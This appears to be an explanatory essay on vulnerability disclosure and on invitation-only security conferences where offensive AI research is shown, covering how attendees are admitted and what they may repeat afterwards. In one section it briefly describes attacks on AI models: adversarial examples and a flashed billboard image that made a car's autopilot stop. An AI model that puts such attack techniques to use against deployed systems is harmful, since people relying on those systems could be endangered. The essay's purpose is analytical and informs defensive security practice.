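# Invitation-only security conferences and the disclosure of offensive AI research

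## How security research is shared, and what offensive AI research means

Security researchers look for weaknesses in computer systems, ideally before criminals or hostile governments use them. A researcher who finds one has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail, and people in the field have argued about those decisions since the late 1980s. Many findings eventually reach the public through a conference talk, a paper or an entry in a public catalogue. Researchers present some findings first at invitation-only meetings. These meetings now include work on using artificial intelligence (AI) to attack software and on attacking AI systems themselves.

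### One flaw, from discovery to public record

Harbour is a hypothetical program that hospitals install on their own servers to share scanned documents. It checks who users are when they open a folder, but not when they request a single file by its number. A researcher testing her own copy changes the number in a request and gets a file that belongs to a different account.

The missing check is a vulnerability. The *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which govern the CVE Program's international catalogue of known flaws, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker could read private information, make unauthorised changes, or stop the product working. Harbour's flaw affects confidentiality.

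An exploit is a piece of code or a series of steps for using a vulnerability. For Harbour, it could be a short script that requests every file number in turn and saves whatever comes back. The researcher needs less, so she writes a proof of concept, a cut-down version that fetches one test file and stops.

Until the company hears of the flaw, it is a zero-day, meaning a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports findings from Google's threat analysts, who use the term more narrowly, only for flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them. Harbour's flaw would not yet count under that definition, because nobody has used it in an attack.

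The researcher now writes to the company. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, describes what should happen next. The company acknowledges the report within a fixed time, such as two or three business days. It judges how serious the flaw is, writes a fix and lets the researcher test it. Its developers also search for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the product, which in Harbour's case might turn up a second unchecked request. Meanwhile, the two sides usually agree on an embargo, a period in which neither makes any details public.

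The repair goes out as a patch, an update that adds the missing check. It protects only the hospitals that install it, and its release also helps attackers, who can compare the old version with the new one to see what changed. Greig reported that Google's analysts suspect some attackers now find it easier to have AI make that comparison than to look for new zero-days. A hospital that is slow to update may well be in more danger in the days after the patch than in the weeks before it.

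In the last step, the flaw enters the public record under a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2014-12345. The record includes a short description and references. Software companies, research groups and national response teams can apply for authority to assign these numbers, and 502 organisations had it by the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). If Harbour's maker is one of them, it gets the first chance to assign the number. Whoever assigns the number must ensure that the flaw becomes public or else withdraw the number. The CVE Program does not specify when to publish or whom to warn first.

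A CVE number means that a flaw is publicly known, not that anyone has used it. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE numbers published in 2026 by 13 November, and that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning. It puts the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. In CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026), Josh Bressers of VulnCheck put the number of flaws known to have led to real attacks at 1,363.

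### Secrecy, publication and the compromise between them

Harbour's story went smoothly because both sides behaved well. The company might have ignored the report or threatened to sue, and the researcher might have published that same afternoon. For decades, people have held three competing positions on what she ought to do.

Non-disclosure means keeping the details from the public for good. Companies have selfish reasons to like it, such as avoiding bad press, but there is also a serious argument for it, which is that publication reaches attackers immediately while users install patches slowly. eWeek's *When to Shed Light* gives the example of Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that spread in January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, even though Microsoft had issued a patch the previous July. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*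 describes a campaign called anti.security.is, which argued that researchers should stop publishing flaws and exploits altogether because each one armed people who could never have found it themselves. It is hard to establish how well non-disclosure works because, as CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* points out, undisclosed flaws are hidden and data on them are therefore scarce.

Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw at once, whether or not a fix exists. The best argument for it is that the flaw exists even if nobody publishes it. An attacker may find it independently, and unless someone warns the hospital running Harbour, it cannot switch the program off or restrict access to it. A defence of the practice from USENIX (1999), an association of computing professionals, described its sole purpose as giving security-minded people enough knowledge to judge their risks and act, and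 denied that it was about publishing specific exploits. CERT/CC describes a harsher version, in which the finder typically releases proof-of-concept code too and may not contact the vendor at all. Supporters and critics of full disclosure have therefore sometimes been arguing about different practices.

The full disclosure movement grew out of irritation as much as principle. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) describes how, in the late 1980s and the 1990s, people who found flaws shared them through email lists and online bulletins such as Security Digest and Bugtraq. Private reports to vendors often led nowhere, and *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) traces the movement to finders who got fed up with companies that ignored flaws or tried to hide them. Publishing flaws gave finders leverage, and it seems to have worked. Weld Pond, a member of the hacker group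 L0pht, remarked that Microsoft and Lotus had recently produced fixes for his reports in as little as two weeks.

He therefore concluded that if vendors now responded, it made sense to tell them first. He also saw that quick vendors did not solve everything, because users were still failing to install patches. Around the turn of the century, another hacker, known as Rain Forest Puppy, wrote a policy of going to vendors privately, provided that they fixed things promptly. flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure* dates the policy to 2001, but only as a guess, because the text is undated.

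Agreement on a common rule took much longer. In February 2002 Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal (Weld Pond's real name) proposed an internet standard for disclosure. Five months later, Morgenstern and Parker (2002), in *The Realities of Disclosure*, complained that it had met a tepid reception. Shepherd (2003) still found no formal, accepted and enforced practice after almost a decade of debate. Microsoft favoured the name "responsible disclosure", which suggested that other approaches were irresponsible, and later switched to "coordinated".

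Most of the field now accepts coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline, commonly 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports between finders and vendors since 1988, according to *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). In *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, CERT/CC explains that it prefers coordination because users deserve to know about flaws in what they use and how the vendor handles them, but publishing before a remedy exists exposes them to attack.

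Coordinated disclosure differs from non-disclosure because it sets a deadline. The deadline keeps a vendor from delaying forever, since the finder can still threaten full disclosure. The vendor can do little to remove that threat. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, an order to US government agencies, reminds them that anyone who holds information about a flaw can publish it at any time. Coordination therefore depends on consent and lasts only while both sides think it is worthwhile.

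### AI as the tool and AI as the target

The phrase "offensive AI research" covers both attacks that use AI and attacks against AI, which have little in common. Girhepuje, Verma and Raina (2024) make this division in *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity*. *Graph of Effort* (2025) makes it too, and calls attacks against AI "adversarial machine learning".

AI-driven flaw finding is the use of AI to find, exploit or repair flaws in ordinary software. For example, engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, connected Anthropic's AI models to their existing automated testing equipment and used them to search old browser code. The combined system found and fixed 271 bugs for Firefox 150, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). AI was the new part of this work, which looked for the same kinds of bugs that human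 researchers have always looked for.

Work of this kind is "offensive" even when a defender does it, because a thief could use the same skills that a researcher uses to find a way into Firefox for Mozilla. Some researchers see that overlap as a reason to continue. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents (programs that carry out many steps with little human guidance) make it practical to attack obscure systems that used to be too much trouble, so defenders need agents that attack their own systems first. This is a strong argument for defenders having such tools, but it does not by itself settle who else should see how the tools work.

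An attack on a model is an attempt to make an AI system behave against the intentions of its developer or user, or reveal what it should not. Girhepuje and colleagues describe a case in which researchers flashed the image of a stop sign on a digital billboard for 0.42 seconds, and a Tesla on autopilot stopped. The researchers did this by showing the car's vision system something it misread, without breaking into the car's computer or altering its code. The textbook form of this kind of attack is the adversarial example. An attacker takes an input *x*, such as a photograph, and adds a change *δ* so slight that a person may not notice it. The attack succeeds if the model puts *x* + *δ* in a different category from *x*.

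The survey also classifies deepfakes and propaganda as offensive uses of AI. These deceive people without exploiting a product flaw, so researchers have no maintainer to warn, and the disclosure debate hardly covers them.

The difference between the two senses is important for disclosure. Harbour's developers could find the line of code where the check was missing, but a model's behaviour comes from training, so its developer may have no single line to correct. The CVE Program forbids its members to decide whether a flaw gets a number based solely on the product's use of AI, so flaws in AI products are eligible like any others. It is harder to decide whether a model's bad answer counts as a vulnerability.

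### Where researchers show attack work

A researcher with a finding of either sort can take it to three kinds of meeting. They reward her differently.

Open hacker conferences, such as DEF CON in Las Vegas, the best known, admit anyone who pays. The organisers pick speakers from proposals, and a live demonstration counts for more than a polished argument. The attraction is a large and varied audience of hobbyists, corporate security staff, journalists, police and probably a few criminals. Speakers get credit quickly, through reputation and job offers. Feedback mostly comes after the talk, when other people try the technique and find out where it fails. Slides and video often stay online for years, but their claims may be unchecked.

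Before an academic security conference accepts a paper, other specialists read it in full, question its method and often demand more experiments, a process that takes months. The conference then publishes the paper in its proceedings, where later authors can cite it, and the paper counts towards a doctorate or a professorship. According to *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, papers describing attacks were once more controversial than they are now, and reviewers today generally expect them to offer more than a break-in, such as a repair or a lesson for future designs. The same paper notes a general preference for disclosure in stages over immediate release.

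A closed venue is a conference or workshop, such as Offensive AI Con, whose organisers choose each attendee. The audience is small, and the organisers can fill it with people who build or defend the systems under discussion. A speaker there can show unfinished work, or admit that an attack fails half the time, with less fear of press coverage. However, she gives up some credit, because outsiders may never learn that she was first. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. There may also be no permanent record unless she later publishes one, and a rival who makes the same discovery and publishes it will be credited with it.

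A researcher can use all three in turn, with a private showing in spring, a paper in summer and a public demonstration after that. Coordinated disclosure has two main audiences, the maintainer who can repair the flaw and the public who must live with it. Starting at a closed venue adds a third audience, who may be unable to fix the flaw but hear of it before the users at risk. CISA and its partners warn that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak, even by accident. By that reasoning, telling a hundred guests about a flaw makes a leak more likely, even if the guests are carefully chosen. CISA and its partners also warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the flaw on their own.

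But much offensive AI research concerns more than a single flaw. A researcher may have a method that finds hundreds of flaws, or a way to mislead many different models, so she has no single maintainer to notify and no obvious date on which the danger ends. Presenting the work privately to defenders might be the most careful first step, or it might just give a few well-connected people a head start. The effect depends on who is invited, what they may repeat outside, and whether the people left out ever learn the rest.

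## Who is admitted to a closed security conference

The organisers of the DC AI Security Forum (2026) described their one-day meeting in Washington in June 2026 as "invite-only", but the same web page offered an application form to anyone who wanted to attend. OpenAI held a security conference in May 2025 and invited people by name. The organisers chose the audience in both cases, and the term "invitation-only" is used for both arrangements, although they exclude different people.

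### Four filters

The researcher who found the flaw in Harbour, the hypothetical document-sharing program, now wants to attend a conference. Organisers can limit her access in four ways, and most organisers use more than one.

Organisers who admit people by personal invitation draw up a list of names and write to the people on it. OpenAI did this for its Security Research Conference, held at its San Francisco headquarters. One guest was Tim Van hamme, co-founder of Blue41, a startup that protects AI agents. Blue41 announced this in a news item, *Invited to OpenAI's Security Conference*. The Harbour researcher cannot apply to an event like that. She can be invited only if someone who helps draw up the list already knows her or knows of her.

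When a conference reviews applications, anyone may apply, and the organisers accept or refuse each person. The review can continue after a ticket is sold. At HackAIcon, a ticket holder who cannot attend may transfer the ticket only to someone with a similar profile, and the organisers review that person before approving the transfer.

A high ticket price limits who can attend without anyone vetting the buyers. For May 2026, OffensiveCon, a conference on offensive security, sold tickets to the public that combined a four-day course with entry to the conference for 6,300 euros including tax. One of the courses, on using AI to find bugs, sold out. Such prices favour people whose employers pay, and in security those employers are often large companies, specialist firms and governments.

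The last filter is the selection of speakers, which affects who gets in because speakers usually attend free. Some organisers take proposals from anyone, while others look for speakers themselves. Stanford Security Lab had a committee choose the programme for its June 2026 conference, *The Real World AI Security conference 2026* (2026), and asks the public to nominate speakers for the next one. Nomination can give an unknown researcher a chance, but only if someone else puts her name forward.

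Strictly speaking, an invitation-only event admits people only by personal invitation. The slightly wider term "closed venue" also covers events whose organisers choose attendees from applications. A high price does not make a venue closed, nor does a demanding selection of speakers like DEF CON's. A closed venue can still hold a public call for talks, as Offensive AI Con does.

### Offensive AI Con

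Offensive AI Con, which is invite-only, first met from 5 to 8 October 2025 at two neighbouring hotels in Oceanside, near San Diego. It mostly covers AI-driven flaw finding and other uses of AI in attacks, with less on attacks against AI models. Help Net Security's *Offensive AI Con 2026* lists the second edition for 4 to 7 October 2026, with the same venue and invite-only rule.

The best evidence of how the organisers of Offensive AI Con meant to choose people is an FAQ they wrote before 25 March 2025, when they were still planning the first edition. It survives in a copy of the conference's website on another site. According to the FAQ, the organisations RemoteThreat, Dreadnode and DevSec ran the event, and Dreadnode provided the initial funding.

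The organisers planned to send invitations in waves. An invited guest would pay between $1,995 and $2,495, depending on the wave, the guest's organisation, the budget and the mix of people who had signed up. The ticket would cover three nights in a four-star hotel, the talks and all meals. A guest could also refer colleagues, who would pay $3,995 each, up to about twice the invited guest's price. A company with one well-known employee could therefore pay to bring several unknown ones, while an unknown researcher working alone had nobody to refer her.

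They also aimed for an audience split equally between AI labs, offensive researchers, security firms and government (in which they included the US military and intelligence agencies). Nobody appears to have published a count of who came in 2025, so it is unclear whether they met that target. An equal split would give an employee of an AI lab far better odds of getting a place than an independent researcher, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, while thousands of people do offensive security research.

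The four groups also leave out people who maintain ordinary software, such as Harbour's developers or the volunteers behind an open-source library. Some will get in anyway as employees of a security firm or an AI lab, but the organisers did not set out to invite maintainers. This matters less for attacks on models, because the labs that attend maintain the models themselves. For a flaw in a router, the quarter-each plan could admit many people who know how to exploit it without admitting anyone who can fix it.

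The organisers planned to limit some sessions to US citizens for national security reasons, and they had a separate library room for restricted material. A foreign engineer at an American AI lab could therefore be invited and pay for a ticket but still be excluded from some sessions.

Speakers had an easier way in. Offensive AI Con's *Call for Speakers* (2026) was open to anyone from 1 June to 31 July 2026. The organisers preferred working systems with measured results to ideas, and they ruled out product pitches and submissions written by AI. Successful speakers would get a free ticket, and the main speaker on each talk would also get a free room for three nights. The Harbour researcher could therefore attend without an invitation if she had built something good enough and was willing to give a talk about it. This route does not help a hospital administrator who only wants to listen.

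### AI Security Forum

The AI Security Forum is a series of meetings about protecting AI systems, whose organisers review applications to decide who can attend. Earlier events took place around DEF CON and the Paris AI Action Summit, a gathering of governments. The 2025 Washington meeting was held on 9 July at the National Press Club (AI Security Forum, 2025). The organisers later estimated that about 150 people took part. They came from AI companies such as Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA, US departments including Homeland Security and Commerce, and research institutions.

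For 2026 the organisers said they wanted people actively engaged in securing AI systems and infrastructure, and they listed diplomacy, biosecurity and nuclear security among the fields of interest. Security engineers were therefore competing for places with applicants such as congressional aides. The organisers reviewed applications as they arrived, which favoured people who heard about the event early.

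A conference with an application form may still not be socially open. The 2025 page lists 30 speakers, workshop leads and organisers. Eight of them worked at RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US government, and two were members of Congress. One worked at NVIDIA, and none worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. This line-up is reasonable for a forum that was mostly about policy, with workshops on hardware, on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and on cooperation between government and industry. But it suggests that the organisers chose speakers and workshop leads largely from circles they knew, however they handled applications to attend.

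Once applications for the forum's 2025 meeting had closed, the organisers invited everyone who had missed out to the evening reception, where they could meet people who had been in the workshops. The meeting was a project of a nonprofit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, so its organisers were under less commercial pressure than many.

### [un]prompted

[un]prompted is a conference for people who work on AI security, covering both the use of AI in attack and defence and attacks on AI systems. It is run by volunteers and covers much of the same ground as Offensive AI Con, with far fewer restrictions on who can attend. The first edition took place in San Francisco on 3 and 4 March 2026. An attendee, wkandek (2026), reported that the event was oversubscribed, with more than 700 people in the building and more than 1,500 online. People who could not get a place in person could watch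 from home.

The registration page, [un]prompted's *The AI Security Practitioner Conference*, lists a $175 ticket for practitioners but does not specify which edition the price is for. Anyone who could not afford it could ask for a free ticket. The cheapest ticket planned for Offensive AI Con in 2025 cost more than eleven times as much, but it included the hotel. [un]prompted's guests had to find and pay for their own in San Francisco, so the full costs of attending differed by less than the ticket prices.

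The organisers were much more selective about talks. For the March edition they ran a public call from 15 December 2025 to 29 January 2026, in [un]prompted's *Call for Speakers* (2025), and asked for specific examples, data and an honest account of what had failed. For the October 2026 edition they also published how they would score proposals. [un]prompted's *Call for Speakers* (2026) sets out a first review in which the reviewers do not know who wrote the proposal. They give 40% of the score for technical depth, 40% for the quality of the evidence, 10% for relevance to practitioners and 10% for novelty. In symbols, a proposal's score is

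S = 0.4D + 0.4E + 0.1R + 0.1N

where D is depth, E evidence, R relevance and N novelty.

Suppose reviewers mark each item out of ten. A careful study of a familiar attack might get 9 for depth, 9 for evidence, 5 for relevance and 4 for novelty, for a weighted score of 8.1. A startling new idea with little testing might get 7, 4, 8 and 10, for a score of 6.2. Favoring the careful study is defensible in a field with a lot of hype, and it suits an outsider with good data. Someone with an important early finding that she has not had time to test might do better at a small private meeting.

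After scoring the proposals blind, the reviewers make a second pass in which they learn who the speakers are and consider their track record, including how well they have spoken before. The organisers state that the blind scores determine the ranking and that track record only breaks ties. They do not say in the call how many proposals tie, so it is unclear how much track record matters in practice. They also warn that early proposals stand a better chance, which gives a small advantage to anyone who already follows the conference.

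### The argument for choosing the audience

People who run closed events have a serious case for them. Dave Aitel, a veteran security researcher, made much of it in a message to his Dailydave mailing list on 8 October 2025, just after returning from the first Offensive AI Con. Aitel (2025), in *Offensive AI Con*, called the conference a great event, and especially smooth for a first attempt.

One argument for invitation-only admission is that people who were invited and paid to attend are more likely to take the event seriously than people who wandered in. Aitel wrote that with an invite-only conference "you just in general get less shenanigans". He also thought that people listened harder because the talks weren't recorded, so anyone who skipped one had missed it for good. But the organisers of an open conference could also choose not to record talks, and might get the same attention. Aitel's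 account supports the claim that the audience was committed, but it doesn't show how much of that commitment came from selecting the attendees rather than from the high price or the unrecorded talks.

The next premise is trust. Speakers will show unfinished or dangerous work only to people they believe will handle it sensibly, and organisers who know their guests can leave out those with a bad reputation. This premise bears most directly on disclosure, but Aitel's message contains little evidence for it. An invitation shows that the organisers think well of a guest, and perhaps that her employer is respectable, but not what she will do when she gets home. At another closed conference, Aitel himself gave a private presentation about an OpenAI project called Aardvark, which was then described in the newsletter Executive Offense. The newsletter's author had worried about the heavy non-disclosure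 agreements that came with attendance, but described the project anyway because several other guests, who were presumably trusted too, had already blogged about it.

Finally, supporters of selection argue that a small audience with shared interests has better private conversations. This is Aitel's most convincing argument. He described an opening party where someone told the DJ to turn the music down because the guests were trying to hold 50 little meetings at once. He compared it with Infiltrate, an earlier technical conference, and contrasted it with DEF CON, where he had taken his children that summer and where he went for the company of tens of thousands of hackers. He liked both, but only the smaller event was a place to do business.

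If all three premises hold, a closed conference should produce franker talks and more useful contacts than an open one with the same speakers. The argument is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from people who enjoyed attending. Aitel is an insider who wrote about an event full of his peers within hours of leaving it. The people who could describe the selection's drawbacks were not there to write about the event.

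Some people would also cite speed as a reason to invite speakers directly. In a 2026 blog post, PentesterLab, a company that teaches people to find security flaws, complains that submitting a talk on AI four months ahead has become frightening because the work changes so fast. Organisers who invite speakers directly can do so the week before the event. But a public call can also be quick. For its March edition, [un]prompted accepted proposals until less than five weeks before the event, while Offensive AI Con, which has a closed audience, stopped accepting them about nine weeks ahead.

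### The people left outside

Aitel himself raised the main objection. He worried that a glut of invite-only conferences "locks out people who are underrepresented or not established in the industry". He gave no figures, and his description of the result as "perhaps not ideal" understates the problem.

Organisers invite people they have heard of, and people become known partly by going to conferences. In Blue41's news item, for example, Van hamme's invitation followed the company's selection as a finalist in a startup competition at the RSA Conference, a large industry event. Blue41 then presented the invitation as a sign that its innovations were resonating. None of this is improper, but an equally able researcher who missed the competition would have lacked both the finalist's place and the invitation as credentials. One closed conference does little harm in this way, but if the most interesting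 work moves to a dozen of them with overlapping guest lists, outsiders have fewer places to become known.

Closed admission also disadvantages some defenders. A hospital that runs Harbour has no representative in the room, so it gets no head start on a new attack technique. If the technique is likely to reach attackers soon anyway, the defenders who were not invited are left relatively worse off. This may still be better than telling everyone, including attackers, at the same time. It depends on how quickly the invited people produce something that protects the rest, which they are not obliged to do as a condition of being invited.

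The 2025 conference provides one counterexample, which Aitel reported with delight. One of his favourite talks described a method for analysing compiled programs with language models, and one of its two presenters was apparently 16 years old. This shows that a closed venue can admit someone without a long career. But he attended as a speaker and was exceptional, while the objection concerns capable but unexceptional newcomers, who gain the most from listening.

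Price also limits who can attend. An independent researcher would have paid about $2,000, plus airfare, for the planned ticket to Offensive AI Con in 2025. Sponsorship can lower prices, and the organisers waited for it before setting theirs. But it also gives companies influence, or at least raises the suspicion that they have it. Dreadnode, a firm with an interest in offensive AI, provided the seed money and was one of the organisers, so it had a say in who attended. The organisers limited commercial use of the event by banning product pitches and vendor halls, but this did not affect who was invited.

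Visa rules also limit who can speak. Offensive AI Con's organisers told prospective speakers for 2026 that they could not sponsor visas. Citizens of countries in the US visa waiver programme can usually make a short visit without one, but everyone else has to obtain one independently. A researcher in India or Nigeria whose talk was accepted at the end of August could have five weeks to get permission to enter the country. The organisers of [un]prompted also planned to notify their October speakers about five weeks ahead, so visa delays can exclude speakers from an open conference in San Francisco, even one with a public call and blind review, as well as from a closed one in Oceanside.

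The organisers of the citizens-only sessions excluded foreigners deliberately. Governments have reasons for such rules, and officials may refuse to discuss some subjects without them. The main advantage of citizenship as a test is that it is easy to check. But it is a poor guide to whether someone can keep a secret or needs to know it, and it would exclude a foreign maintainer whose product was under discussion.

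Organisers have partly addressed most of these problems. Offensive AI Con offers a travel stipend to speakers from universities and from startups in their first (seed) round of investment, and invites anyone worried about travel costs to get in touch. [un]prompted does not pay for travel or lodging, but it offers mentoring to first-time conference speakers and requires all speakers to rehearse in front of committee members. Unprompted.au's *Call for Speakers* announces an Australian version of the conference in Sydney on 18 and 19 September 2026, for which local researchers would not need an international flight or a visa.

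These measures mostly help people who have something to present. For listeners, the effective remedies are cheap tickets, free places on request, and a video stream. All three are easier at an open event, and a public stream in particular would defeat the purpose of vetting attendees at a closed one. A closed conference could still reserve some places for applicants whom none of the organisers know. If it already has targets of a quarter for some groups, it could set aside a tenth for these applicants without much difficulty.

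### What studies of scientific meetings found

Security conferences have attracted little research of this kind, but economists have studied scientific conferences, and some of their work tests whether meeting in person has any effect. The Gordon Research Conferences, which began in 1931, are probably the closest equivalent to a closed security venue. Scientists attend them to discuss work they have not yet published, and the schedule leaves afternoons free for informal talk, according to the conferences' *About GRC*.

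Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary colocation and collaborative discovery*, used data on attendees of these meetings. They noted that researchers knew much about the effects of working near someone for years but very little about the effects of spending a few days together. The study covered more than 1,200 attendees at 15 conferences, according to ESSEC Knowledge's *Make the Most of Your Time (and Money)*, a summary from Chai's business school. Their estimates suggest that attending makes new collaborations more likely. Any study of this type has to account for the possibility that people admitted to a prestigious meeting would have found new colleagues anyway, because they are more sociable or better researchers.

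Hurricane Isaac offered a way to avoid that problem. In late August 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans at less than 48 hours' notice because the hurricane was approaching. The people who had planned to go were typical of those who attend, and the cancellation affected them regardless of how sociable they were. Fernanda Leite Lopez de Leon, Ben McQuillin and Raquel Campos compared them with those who attended a rival event, the Midwest Political Science Association's conference, over the years from 2009 to 2012. The sample included 17,468 academics, according to a University of Kent summary.

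Their method, known as difference-in-differences, compares two changes. Call the output of the people due at the cancelled meeting A, and that of the people at the Midwest meeting M. The estimated effect of the cancellation is

(A in 2012 − A in earlier years) − (M in 2012 − M in earlier years)

The second bracket removes any change that affected political science in general. The remainder is the effect of the lost meeting, as long as the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports that the academics due in New Orleans should have gone on to produce 624 joint papers, and that 76 of those, about 12%, never appeared. That is a substantial loss for a meeting that would have lasted only a long weekend.

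A companion study, *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2020), applied difference-in-differences to 29,142 papers and found that presenting a paper at the conference raised its chance of being cited at all within four years by five percentage points. In a post of the same title about an earlier draft, the blogger AS (2014) identified junior researchers and people at less prestigious institutions as the main beneficiaries. Established authors have other ways to get noticed. This is relevant to Aitel's worry because, if security works similarly, a guest list based on reputation gives places to the people who need them least.

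The third piece of evidence is an experiment described in *Colocation and Scientific Collaboration* (Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues, 2012). It involved researchers from across the hospitals and research centres of the Harvard Medical School system who were interested in applying for a grant. The experimenters randomly chose which of them would meet face to face, then tracked who applied together. In the results published later, sharing one structured 90-minute session raised the chance that a given pair would apply together by about 75%, from 0.16% to 0.28%. A room of 50 people contains 1,225 pairs, so on those figures one session would add one or two joint applications.

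The Harvard pairs were drawn at random, without regard to their reputations or whether they were likely to get on. An open conference may therefore be able to offer at least part of what Aitel enjoyed in Oceanside if its organisers introduce people to each other. The organisers of [un]prompted seem to think so. They opened the March 2026 edition with a talk titled "Research conferences aren't effective". According to the abstract in Thinkst's *Opening Words* (2026), people at conferences depend on random encounters with between three and twelve others, and the talk would present a plan for doing better. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), a US funder, has used the same idea in its Scialog meetings since 2010 and regularly measures how well the format works. RCSA (2025) quotes one of the researchers involved, Zajdela, on the value of designing encounters between people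 of different backgrounds and opinions. Such encounters are harder to arrange when the guest list is drawn from one professional circle.

These studies looked at settings that differ from a closed security conference. The cancelled meeting normally attracted about 3,000 people from more than 700 institutions, so the hurricane studies show that conferences are useful, but not that small or closed ones are in particular. The Harvard researchers all belonged to one medical system and had a grant to apply for, which gave them a reason to cooperate and some assurance about each other. Researchers at a security conference may work for competing firms or rival governments.

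The measures of success also differ. Economists counted joint papers, citations and grant applications, all of which leave a public trace. Someone judging a closed security conference would want to know how many flaws were fixed because of it, how much sooner, and how many leaked before they were fixed. Two guests who work together might produce a repair for millions of users or a better exploit for one client, and either would count as one collaboration.

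Above all, security researchers, unlike most political scientists and biologists, have adversaries who want to see their drafts. A guest who hears about an unpatched flaw can use it to break into something, or mention it to someone who will, whereas the worst a scientist can do with an unpublished result heard at a Gordon conference is publish it first.

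## What participants may repeat outside the room

After choosing their guests, organisers have to decide what those guests may repeat outside the room. There are a few standard rules, and some organisers apply several at one event. The rules protect different things, so one that suits a nervous speaker can be useless to people who run a program with an unpatched flaw.

### Names, content and copies

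Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may use whatever they hear, but they may not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for, or who else was there. Chatham House, a London think tank that studies international affairs, adopted the rule in 1927, according to Resources for the Future's *Chatham House Rule*. Any group can use the rule, which is meant to encourage candour. For example, an engineer at an AI company can admit that a safeguard failed without her employer being named in the press.

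Under the Chatham House Rule, a listener may publish everything she heard, in full detail, if she does not identify the speakers or other participants. Chatham House holds some events off the record because it does not always consider the Rule strict enough. The Rule also protects speakers less well in a small field. If only two teams in the world have built a certain tool, an accurate summary of a talk about it nearly identifies the speaker.

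The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) limits where the content may go. Britain's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre created it in 1999, and FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, took the lead in standardising it in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. Version 2.0 dates from August 2022, and INCIBE's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it as the current one. The person who supplies the information, whom FIRST calls the source, chooses a label. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines them as follows:

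- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. At a meeting, that means the people present, who may tell nobody else.
- TLP:AMBER lets recipients tell colleagues and their organisation's clients, but only those who need to know in order to prevent harm.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT is a variant of AMBER that leaves out the clients.
- TLP:GREEN lets recipients tell other people in their community, but not through public channels. Unless the source says otherwise, the community is everyone who works in cybersecurity and defence.
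- TLP:CLEAR lets recipients tell anyone.

The source can add restrictions, and a recipient who wants to share more widely must get the source's explicit permission. TLP and the Chatham House Rule can apply to the same meeting. Under TLP:GREEN alone, a guest may tell a friend at another security firm what a speaker said and who she was. If the Chatham House Rule also applies, the guest may repeat what was said but may not identify the speaker.

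Neither rule has legal force by itself, and FIRST sets no penalty for ignoring a label. An organiser who wants a penalty can ask guests to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that lets the other side sue over a breach. An NDA can cover almost anything, including the fact that the meeting took place. But someone has to be willing to sue, and by then the information has already leaked. Some defenders, such as the volunteers and company engineers who handle security for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, cannot enter into an NDA because their group is not a formal body.

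A ban on recording makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. Frommer, in *An Ethical Code for Conferences*, describes asking a scientific audience not to photograph his unpublished work. Five minutes into the talk, he saw several people recording him on their phones. He asked again and they lowered their phones, but ten minutes later the same people were recording again, and one of them continued after a third request.

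Participants without phones can still take notes, so a recording ban protects long, exact material, such as source code or a table of results, better than it protects a short idea. For example, an attacker exploits the Harbour flaw by changing the file number in a request, which no listener would need a photograph to remember.

### The rules at two AI security conferences

AI Security Forum's *Information Sharing Policy*, last edited in August 2024, sets the rule session by session. By default, participants may use what they hear but should be discreet about sensitive details. Some sessions fall under the Chatham House Rule. The organisers record others for the public, after telling the speakers in advance and letting them opt out. They show each session's rule on the opening slides, announce it and print it in the programme. This repetition is sensible, because a guest who attends sessions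 with different rules can forget which one applied to what she heard.

The policy is stricter about the press. The organisers expected no journalists, barred any quotation of attendees in public reporting, and told anyone thinking of covering the event to ask for permission. This is awkward because the default rule apparently lets an ordinary participant blog about what she learned, with discretion, while a reporter who heard the same things would need permission to quote them.

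Anyone who breaks the policy may be unwelcome at future events, and the organisers reserve the right to impose other consequences. Exclusion is a serious threat to someone who depends on these meetings for her work, but it does little to deter a guest who has already got what she came for.

Offensive AI Con left more of the choice to its speakers in 2026. By submitting a talk, they authorised the organisers to record it and publicise its description, unless they marked it TLP:RED. Guests could photograph the slides of an ordinary talk. To prevent this, a speaker had to either object at the start or put the RED label in the footer of every slide. Speakers who did not want to be photographed themselves got a red lanyard. Speakers kept ownership of their research.

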